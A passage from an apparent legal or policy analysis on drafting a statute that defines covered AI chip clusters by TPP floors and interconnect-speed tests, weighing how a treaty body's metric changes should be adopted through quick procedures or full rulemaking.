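and the statute can set out the formula for TPP in full. But the treaty body could still add a separate test, such as memory, to which a floor on processing power would not apply. A better clause protects the cluster itself, whichever test the treaty body uses:

> A set of AI chips is not a covered chip cluster if its total TPP, calculated by the formula in this Act, is 63,360 or less.

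This clause still depends on what counts as one set of chips. Suppose a third firm has offices in two cities, each with one eight-chip server, connected by a 10-gigabit link. Each office counts separately because the servers are in different places, do not share work, and have a link slower than the draft's 25 gigabits per second. Each therefore has exactly 8 H100-equivalents, which does not exceed a limit of 8. If the treaty body lowered the link test to 5 gigabits per second, the two offices would become one cluster of 16, even though the limit, the unit and the floor had not changed.

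Congress is unlikely to foresee every change of this kind. It could instead reserve the quick procedure for changes to the number and require a full rulemaking, with public comment and published findings, for any change to the unit, the tests or the rules for counting chips together. The firm with two offices would then have a chance to object before it had to register. But a full rulemaking would also delay some changes of metric that are urgent and justified. If a new chip could train models with half as many operations as an H100, American buyers could build unregistered clusters of it until the Secretary finished the rule.
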